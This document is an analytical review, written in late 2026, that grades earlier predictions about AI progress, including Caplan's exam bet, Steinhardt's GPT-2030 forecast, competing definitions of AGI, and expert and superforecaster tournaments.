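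Amodei's forecast was less precise. In a podcast interview quoted in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, he said that a model might seem like a generally well-educated person even after an hour of conversation, and that this "could happen in two or three years". In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a related test in which people typed to a person and a program for five minutes and then said which was which. Participants took GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a character, for the human 73% of the time. A determined judge could still catch a model out given an hour, but Amodei did not mention a determined judge. Read charitably, his forecast **held up**, though GPT-4 was already close when he made it.

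Musk spoke at a New York Times conference on 29 November 2023 (Meyer, 2023, *Elon Musk admits X is on death row—but he won't save it*). Sato (2023), who reported the interview as it happened, noted that his answer depended on the definition of intelligence. Musk set aside the highest standard, an AI smarter than the smartest human at anything. He gave less than three years for an AI that could write as good a novel as Rowling, "or" discover new physics, "or" invent new technology. Those three years ended last week.

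Musk's forecast **partly held up**. He was right if one of the three is enough. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-devised method for multiplying n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Most specialists had believed n log n to be the best possible. A new way of calculating is a fair example of new technology, even if it never makes a real computer faster. If Musk meant all three, he was wrong, because no AI-written novel has come near the readership or reputation of Rowling's.

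Musk's later forecasts were bolder and less accurate. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor graded "mostly false". In 2025 he promised an AI smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026 "for sure".

### Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his autumn 2022 labour economics course, marked it like a student's, and gave it a D. In *AI Bet!*, he argued that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped, and he saw no reason to treat this one differently. Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed and bet him $500.

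The terms are unusually good. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each one once. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five. If he thinks that an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, who may replace the exam with an older one. Caplan was known for winning such bets. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, had opened a question in 2020 called *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?*

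GPT-4 came out two months after the bet began, and a reader gave it the same midterm. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan's scale made that an A, which started at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

If each of six exams has an even chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is (6 + 1)/64, or 11%. After seeing the new mark, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%. For Barnett to have the remaining 85–90%, the AI would need about a 90% chance of an A on each exam, assuming the results are independent. One exam result had therefore moved Caplan from expecting about a 50% chance of an A on each exam in 2029 to expecting about 90%.

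Caplan suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the exam, though friends assured him that it did not. He then gave GPT-4 a midterm for a course he had never taught, so there were no old answers. Caplan (2023) reported on 3 April in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it had scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class.

On the first midterm, GPT-4 got full marks for explaining what Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in their writings, but only 3 out of 10 for a question on licensing car mechanics, which required only basic supply and demand. In the same week as Caplan's second test, Landsburg tried GPT-4 on questions from his own final exams at the University of Rochester, and it failed (*GPT-4 Fails Economics*, 2023). In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the exam himself and gave GPT-4 an A, but he was not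 yet sure that it could win the bet.

Models have since become much better at economics. Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in October 2026 that he would reluctantly choose the AI systems of the day over 20 staff who had doctorates or were working towards them. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did. Many of his former colleagues objected, but even those who think he exaggerates would presumably expect these systems to pass an undergraduate midterm.

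The bet is **still open** because Caplan has not conceded and has until 2029 to set the six exams. By the summer of 2023, he was writing that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". His informal forecast of a C in 2023 and a B in 2026 **failed** within three months.

### How Steinhardt built GPT-2030

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most detailed of the fast forecasts. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023), published on 7 June, described an imaginary language model of 2030. He thought most people forecast by adding whatever improvements feel reasonable to the current system, which works badly in a fast-moving field. He preferred to measure the past rate of improvement, continue it, and then adjust for anything likely to speed it up or slow it down.

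His estimate of how much work the model could do shows the method best. It starts with GPT-3 and takes five steps.

1. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and producing one token takes 3.5 × 10^11. The computing power used for training could therefore have produced about 9 × 10^11 tokens.
2. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 500 tokens. At that speed, 9 × 10^11 tokens represent some 3,400 years of thinking.
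3. One projection put the largest training run of 2030 at 4.7 × 10^28 operations, and Metaculus forecasters put it at 2.3 × 10^27. Steinhardt took a middle value of 10^28, about 33,000 times GPT-3's total.
4. Developers get the best results by dividing extra computation evenly between a larger model and more training text. The amount of thinking that a training run could pay for then grows with the square root of the computation, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 had been too large for its training budget, and correcting this gives another factor of four. The result is about 2.5 million years.
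5. Developers might run short of good text, so Steinhardt reduced the 180-fold growth to 100-fold and settled on 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. By his own steps the middle figure should be nearer 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range.

He also expected each copy to work about five times as fast as a person. The company that trained the model could then get 1.8 million years of work done in 2.4 months. He measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute in April 2023, which is almost exactly human speed.

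For quality, as opposed to quantity, Steinhardt relied on test scores. In 2022 Google's Minerva model reached 50% on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, and the best score had risen by more than 30 points in a year. Metaculus forecasters expected 92% by 2025, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils, in 2028. Models reached both milestones early. OpenAI's first reasoning model scored about 95% on MATH problems in 2024, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold.

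Steinhardt used judgement to extend his forecast from contests to research, because language models were not yet proving research theorems in 2023 and so there was no trend to extrapolate. He expected them to do so because software can check proofs automatically, which lets a model practise with feedback, and because evolution did not shape people for mathematics, so there is nothing special about the human level of ability. He concluded that GPT-2030 would probably be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems.

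Steinhardt's programming forecast started from GPT-4, which did well on companies' job interview questions but badly in competitions. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Contest problems are short and precisely stated, so this does not show that AI is superhuman at building large programs. Steinhardt also expected models to hack by searching for weaknesses and testing their own attacks, as OpenAI's models did in the UK government's Zero Energy network. That network had no human defenders, which is one reason the broad claim about coding and hacking is **still open**, although the evidence strongly favors Steinhardt's prediction with four years left.

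Steinhardt appears to have underestimated how long models would be able to work without human direction. His "very rough" guess was that a model in 2030 would need it every several hours. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours with no human help. One reader of the 2023 forecast had warned of this kind of error. The reader argued that if a 2030 model would greatly speed up AI research, a 2027 model would speed it up somewhat, so the abilities Steinhardt described should arrive before 2030. They did arrive early, but not necessarily for that reason.

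Steinhardt was less sure about robots, because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari on its own.

### From Navier–Stokes to five random theorems

In a footnote, Steinhardt proposed a test of his claim about mathematics. Someone would give the mathematics professors at the University of California, San Diego five random theorem statements from the Electronic Journal of Combinatorics, which covers the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He gave a 50% chance that GPT-2030 would prove a larger share of them than the median professor and would be faster than the median on those it proved.

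The 2026 results are on much harder problems. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In November came a proof, also made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz on his colleagues' mood after the September and October results: "Most people, I think, are feeling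 grief."

Even some forecasts of fast progress in mathematics were only slightly too early. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a million-dollar problem in 2025. The forecast had a Brier score of 0.36, and the Navier–Stokes solution came about eight months after the deadline.

A famous success is weak evidence about the typical case, because a company can publish its successes and leave out its failures. The October release is better evidence, since the number of attempts is known. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them. No mathematician had solved these problems. The theorems in Steinhardt's test all have known proofs, and most are far easier, so the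 model should do much better on them.

Errors could lower the score, though OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that it withdrew them because of a mistaken sign. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs.

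Most of the professors do not work on combinatorics, so they are a weaker opponent than they may seem. They would also be seeing each theorem for the first time, while a specialist may have spent months on it. Steinhardt did not say how long they would have. In one afternoon, the median professor might well solve none of the five, and the model would need to solve only one. If the median professor solved one, the model would need two. A model with a 60% chance on each theorem would get at least two 91% of the time, while a model with a 30% chance on each would do so only 47% of the time. Five theorems would easily reveal a large gap in ability, but they are too few to separate opponents of similar strength.

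Anyone running the test would have to use theorems published after the model was trained, much as Caplan used a new exam, because the journal is free to read online and the model may have seen the older proofs in training. They would also have to decide whether to measure the model's time by the clock or by the total hours its agents worked. The Navier–Stokes agents would be faster than a professor by the first measure but slower by the second, since they took less than four days by the clock, but 10,000 agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

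The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed more to the result than the 88 hours suggest. The dispute matters less for Steinhardt's test, which starts from a bare statement and allows no hints, and it does not affect the hundreds of other results.

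The exact test is **still open** because it concerns a 2030 model and a contest with real professors. Current models would very probably win that contest. The broader claim, that AI would become better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems, has already **held up**, about four years early. Steinhardt's 50% estimate now looks too low, but it was far bolder than most of what people wrote in June 2023.

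### Why nobody can agree whether AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most mental work. But forecasters in 2023 used the term for very different things, and a prediction can come true under one definition decades before it does under another.

In about November 2023 Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that the expected wait for "weak AGI" on Metaculus had fallen from 20 years to three in only 18 months. Anyone who still called AGI a long-term possibility, he joked, risked being called a dinosaur. He was reporting other people's forecast, which implied a date of about November 2026. To meet the criteria behind it, a single system had to do four things:

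- pass a strict typed version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person;
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense that involves working out what a pronoun refers to;
- score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
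- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, from the screen alone, well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

GPT-4 had nearly met two of these when it came out. OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% on a pronoun test and 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile. Jones and Bergen's experiment suggests that later models can do at least a short version of the first. The video game is a different kind of task. Taylor was unimpressed by the programs that had mastered it because they needed a great deal of practice, trying random moves until something worked and then remembering it.

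A system could therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not count as weak AGI if nobody had tested it on an old Atari game. The limit on SAT papers in the training data is a bigger obstacle for a strict grader. Companies train models on much of the public web and do not publish their training data, so an outsider cannot show that a model saw fewer than ten papers. On a strict reading, the forecast of weak AGI by November 2026 cannot be scored. A charitable grader who ignored the training data would still need to see one system attempt all four tasks.

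The label "weak" was accurate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares several definitions and notes that a 2022 forecasting tournament used stricter criteria than Metaculus. Some surveys asked when machines would outperform people at all tasks. Others asked about transformative AI, which might change the world even if it only helped people with some tasks. The table applies four definitions to the same prediction.

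| Meaning of AGI | Verdict on "AGI by the end of 2026" |
|---|---|
| A program that proves theorems in a proof checker as well as the programmer Victor Taelin, who proposed this definition in 2024 | held up |
| A system that meets Metaculus's four criteria | cannot be scored |
| AI that matches people across most mental work | cannot be scored until someone lists the work |
| AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, physical ones included, at human cost or less | failed |

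The third definition is the most common and the hardest to apply. Furman estimates that AI could replace about 25 of 35 people at the Council of Economic Advisers. To judge whether that is most of the council's mental work, a grader has to decide how much weight to give the work of the other ten, who would choose the questions and check the answers.

Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations was too vague to score, but he made this one more concrete by describing a job. He proposed giving an AI $100,000 and three months to create a product. It would research the market, design the product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price, arrange delivery and collect the revenue. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and thought it "quite likely" that within five years one would do most of these tasks on its own.

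The word "majority" makes the forecast easier to meet, because some steps are much easier than others. Chatbots could already draft market research and generate pictures of a product in 2023, but dealing with a factory that delivers late is harder. Suleyman's forecast is **still open** until about December 2028. The evidence leans towards him, since agents now work for many hours without help, though mostly on computers and not with suppliers. A fair trial would give several agents real money and publish every result.

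### The case for slow progress

Brian Chau, who wrote a newsletter on technology and politics, argued in 2023 that the gains behind recent progress were nearly used up. He said much of the improvement had come from chips and low-level code designed for machine learning. Ordinary software goes through several wasteful steps to translate a program into instructions for the chip. Removing those steps brings a large gain, but only once. Chau argued that larger models would not make up for this, because costs rise steeply with size. He quoted an estimate that a model ten times the size of a $300 million model would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years to train, even on a million chips.

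Chau concluded that progress was slowing or about to slow, and that economists should assume AI would stay close to its 2023 abilities. Both conclusions **failed**. GPT-4 had scored below the fifth percentile in competitive programming, and two and a half years later AI beat the best university teams in the world. Chau's cost calculations may well have been sound, but they applied to only one way of building a better model. Reasoning models improved in another way, by being trained to work through problems at length. Chau had acknowledged that new sources of growth might replace exhausted ones, but thought it improbable. His estimate of a less than 5% chance of AGI by 2043 is **still open**, though it relied on the slowdown that did not happen.

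Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, the best-known critics of language models, are harder to score on speed. Taylor wanted to add LeCun to her 2023 list but could not find a date by which he said AGI would not arrive. He had made claims without dates, such as his 2022 statement that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer a question about this a year later. In 2025 Marcus predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor graded this correct, though it does not show that he had foresight in 2023.

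Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) made the most careful forecast of slow progress. They entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in a contest whose organisers defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to include physical labour and to require that such systems already be in large-scale use by 2043. Neither was sceptical about the technology in general. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting competitions.

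They broke the event into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step needed by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| A huge expansion of chip and power production | 46% |
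| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying any ten probabilities will almost always produce a small number. The steps would need to average about 79% each to reach even 10%, and about 93% to reach 50%. The method is still sound if all ten steps are necessary and the estimates allow for how they depend on each other. But the result will be too low if a world that manages the first few steps is much more likely to manage the rest and the estimates don't reflect that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had allowed for this, and their estimate for chips and power was higher as a result.

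Progress since 2023 bears mainly on the first three steps. If the algorithms and the fast learning were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. If low running costs were certain too, it would reach 10.4%. On their figures, success in mathematics could not raise it further, because the remaining steps include building power stations and avoiding war, which a model cannot do by proving theorems. They also said in advance that language models as good as people at reading and writing would not be enough.

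The forecast of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is still open, and transformative AGI may well not arrive by then. But 0.4% now looks too low, since the software has advanced much faster than a 60% chance over 20 years would suggest. If transformative AGI arrives in time, the forecast's log score will be about −5.5, against −2.3 for a forecast of 10%. If it does not, the two will score almost the same.

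Sanders also bet on the result, on terms that Caplan reprinted in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if the world's yearly output or energy use rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. Sanders then pays him $4,000 worth of shares at July 2023 prices. Otherwise, Barnett pays Sanders $1,000 worth. At those odds, Barnett gains on average if the chance is above 20%. Caplan took a similar bet at the same odds, for output only. He argued that building permits and other political obstacles would hold AI back however capable it became, and asked how output could "more than double in a year". The bet requires growth of only 30%, so his position is less safe than he implied. Both bets are **still open**. Sanders and Caplan seem more likely to win, because ordinary growth is a few per cent a year and the economic figures for 2026 show no jump.

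Hanson arrived at his estimate of "centuries" by asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability in the past 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that most answered less than 10%, and that only one had seen progress speed up. At 10% every 20 years, reaching human ability would take 200 years. The method assumes that the pace stays the same and that experts can judge how far away human ability is before any system has reached it. A researcher in mathematics or translation who answered 10% then would give a very different figure now.

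Hanson also had a personal reason for doubt. He wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that as a student in 1983 he read about impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon match people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI for nine years. He added that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. In the same article he put AGI at about 2150, which is sooner than "centuries" but far later than most other forecasts. Roko Mijic, who writes about AI online, replied to Hanson in 2023 that AI would outperform people at all tasks in about ten years.

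Both forecasts are **still open**. The evidence leans against Hanson's because AI has advanced so much in three years, but "almost all tasks" includes physical ones, and robots remain far behind people at many of those. Mijic's forecast will be settled by about December 2033. Hanson's could be proved wrong in any year, but confirming it would probably take longer than the lifetime of anyone alive today.

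## How groups of forecasters did when scored

Steinhardt, Hanson and Caplan each chose what to predict, which makes their records hard to compare. Several organisers have put the same questions to groups, mostly of researchers and superforecasters, and scored the answers later. Few of these forecasts date from 2023. Some were made between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and others in 2025, when forecasters had seen two years of progress since the pause letter.

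### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the GPT-2030 forecast two years later, commissioned a contest on the prediction platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that OpenAI later used to test GPT-4. The other two involved recognising actions in videos and classifying images altered to fool the system.

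| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

For each result, the forecasters also gave a range they were 90% sure would contain it, and the MATH and MMLU scores both came out above their ranges. The forecasters had expected 52% on MATH by June 2025, but Google's Minerva model came within two points of that three years early. Specialists had not expected such fast progress either. According to Planned Obsolescence, the researchers who built MATH had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size.

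The miss on MATH was so large partly because of luck. Google published Minerva's score on the day of the deadline, and the previous best was about 7%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

A more serious objection is that the forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a separate group, with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

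In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and he scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance of a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was 86.4%, and he had given a 66% chance of that or lower. Both results were well within the range he expected. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did better than Steinhardt on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range, even though they had a month longer and could read his predictions.

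*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from the two rounds that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin. No group of researchers registered forecasts in the first round, so Steinhardt judged their expectations from his own surprise and informal conversations with colleagues. In the second round, he looked at formal predictions from volunteers. He himself suggests that the volunteers may be better forecasters than their colleagues and probably put in more effort. They had also just seen Minerva's score, which made it much easier to believe in another large jump.

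One participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. If others with inside knowledge did the same, the contests measured how well outsiders could forecast.

### What researchers told AI Impacts

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a series of surveys of researchers who had published at leading conferences. She asked them to name the year by which AI had a 50% chance of passing each of 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the surveys from 2016 (352 respondents) and summer 2022 (about 740). The table shows some of the answers. The date in its last row reflects the mathematical results of 2026, which came after Alexander's grading.

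| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
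| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not when Alexander graded it |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The 2016 panel did well by Alexander's count. Six milestones came earlier than it expected and six later, and only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range. Levermore (2023) judged that the panel had expected nine milestones by March 2023 and that ten had happened. He gave the panel a Brier score of 0.21, which would have been worse if the experts had expected everything to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29). Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, only a little worse than the panel, which was good at judging how many milestones AI would pass but much less good at judging which ones.

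The 2022 panel did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than it expected, eight of them outside its 90% range, and none came on time or late. Three of the nine had already happened when Grace sent out the questions, including the poker milestone, which a program called Pluribus had passed in 2019. Respondents might reasonably have assumed that the survey asked only about things that had not happened yet, so Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT passed about three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

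Alexander grades two milestones inconsistently, though the 2022 panel does worse than the 2016 panel whichever way the inconsistency is fixed. He counts human-level speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved when he grades the 2016 panel, but not when he grades the 2022 panel. If he had counted them for both panels, the 2022 panel would have been too slow on 11 milestones instead of nine. If he had counted them for neither panel, the 2016 panel would have been too slow on four and too fast on six.

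The researchers surveyed in 2022 did worse than those surveyed in 2016, which is odd given that they had six more years of evidence. Alexander suspects that many researchers have no date in mind and name a wait that sounds respectable for a hard problem. If so, their dates should slip as time passes. The median milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, half of the six years that had passed. A wait of six years happened to be about right in 2016 and was much too long in 2022. The answers were also sensitive to wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation instead of every task.

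The 2016 panel's record looks somewhat worse now than when Alexander wrote. The panel forecast that AI would prove publishable theorems in 2066, which was 40 years too late. Grading in 2023 could not have revealed the error, because AI had not yet proved such theorems.

Researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Yet in the next survey, in December 2024, 21 months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, the median researcher still expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize.

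### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts by superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It recruited 169 people and asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made their own forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the questions, and the institute published its scoring that September.

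Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
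|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' estimates may have been lower partly because they were slow to notice news. In their initial forecasts for MATH, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, because they had missed Minerva's result, published shortly before the forecasts were due. They later raised their estimates, though Steinhardt thought in 2023 that they were still too low.

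Persuasion did not always improve the forecasts. A reader commenting on the Planned Obsolescence post pointed out that the experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters for the cost of the largest training run in 2030, then lowered them after discussion. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Both groups ended up at $100–180 million, which Ajeya Cotra thought was far too low.

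### Are the experts 65 times as credible?

The last column of the table contains likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave, and it measures how far the outcome should shift trust from one to the other. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted the two groups' views of AI equally in 2022 would then have to be 65/66, or 98.5%, sure that the experts' view was better. This calculation expresses the scores as odds and adds no new evidence, because the logarithm of 65 is the gap between the two groups' total log scores on these questions.

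However, the questions were not independent, because learning the answer to one would have changed a forecaster's estimates for the others. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that stood in June 2023, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the MATH record. A forecaster told in 2022 that language models would soon be much better at mathematics would have raised all four estimates.

If the four questions were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 chance of all four outcomes happening, or about one in 500. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply about one in 32,000. Few participants would have accepted such long odds, since all four outcomes reflected a single burst of progress in one technology.

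Suppose instead that the four outcomes were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, so that whenever AI wins Olympiad gold, it also reaches the other three scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the least likely one, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio falls from 65 to 3.7. If the four questions carried about as much information as two independent ones, the ratio would be the square root of 65, or about 8. A ratio between 4 and 8 seems reasonable. Someone who started out trusting both groups equally would then be 80–90% confident in the experts. Even this range assumes that both groups thought the questions were equally closely linked, which neither group was asked about.

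The choice of questions inflates the ratio as well. These four were among the tournament's biggest surprises, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

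In both fields, the experts expected more of their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about whatever they work on, and in 2022 AI happened to be the field where optimism was more accurate. The hydrogen forecasts came from a separate group of climate experts, so a reader deciding whom to trust about AI can reasonably give the AI questions more weight. But some of the AI experts' advantage probably came from enthusiasm rather than knowledge, and there is no way to tell how much from the four questions.

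The institute compared individual forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individuals in neither group beat either rule. This partly reflects the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, where mechanical rules do well. On the four AI questions, the no-change rule would have done very badly. The median of all the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

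The participants did much better than the public. A comparison sample of educated non-specialists scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the participants' third percentile. Subject knowledge and a forecasting record both seem to help, but the tournament could not show which helps more.

### Forecasts made in 2025

By early 2025 forecasters had more information, and some of them did better. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers for forecasts for the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI describes most of them as fairly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

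| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
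| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is a much better record on test scores than anyone had in 2021. The respondents missed by 20 points on hacking, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing alarming results. They expected too much on software faults. The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an out-of-date figure, since the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, and even from that base, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have produced at most $19 billion.

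The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for computer attacks, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, mainly because of the 30% for weapons. Respondents had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

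Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored a bolder forecast of their own. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They converted each numerical prediction for 2025 into a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

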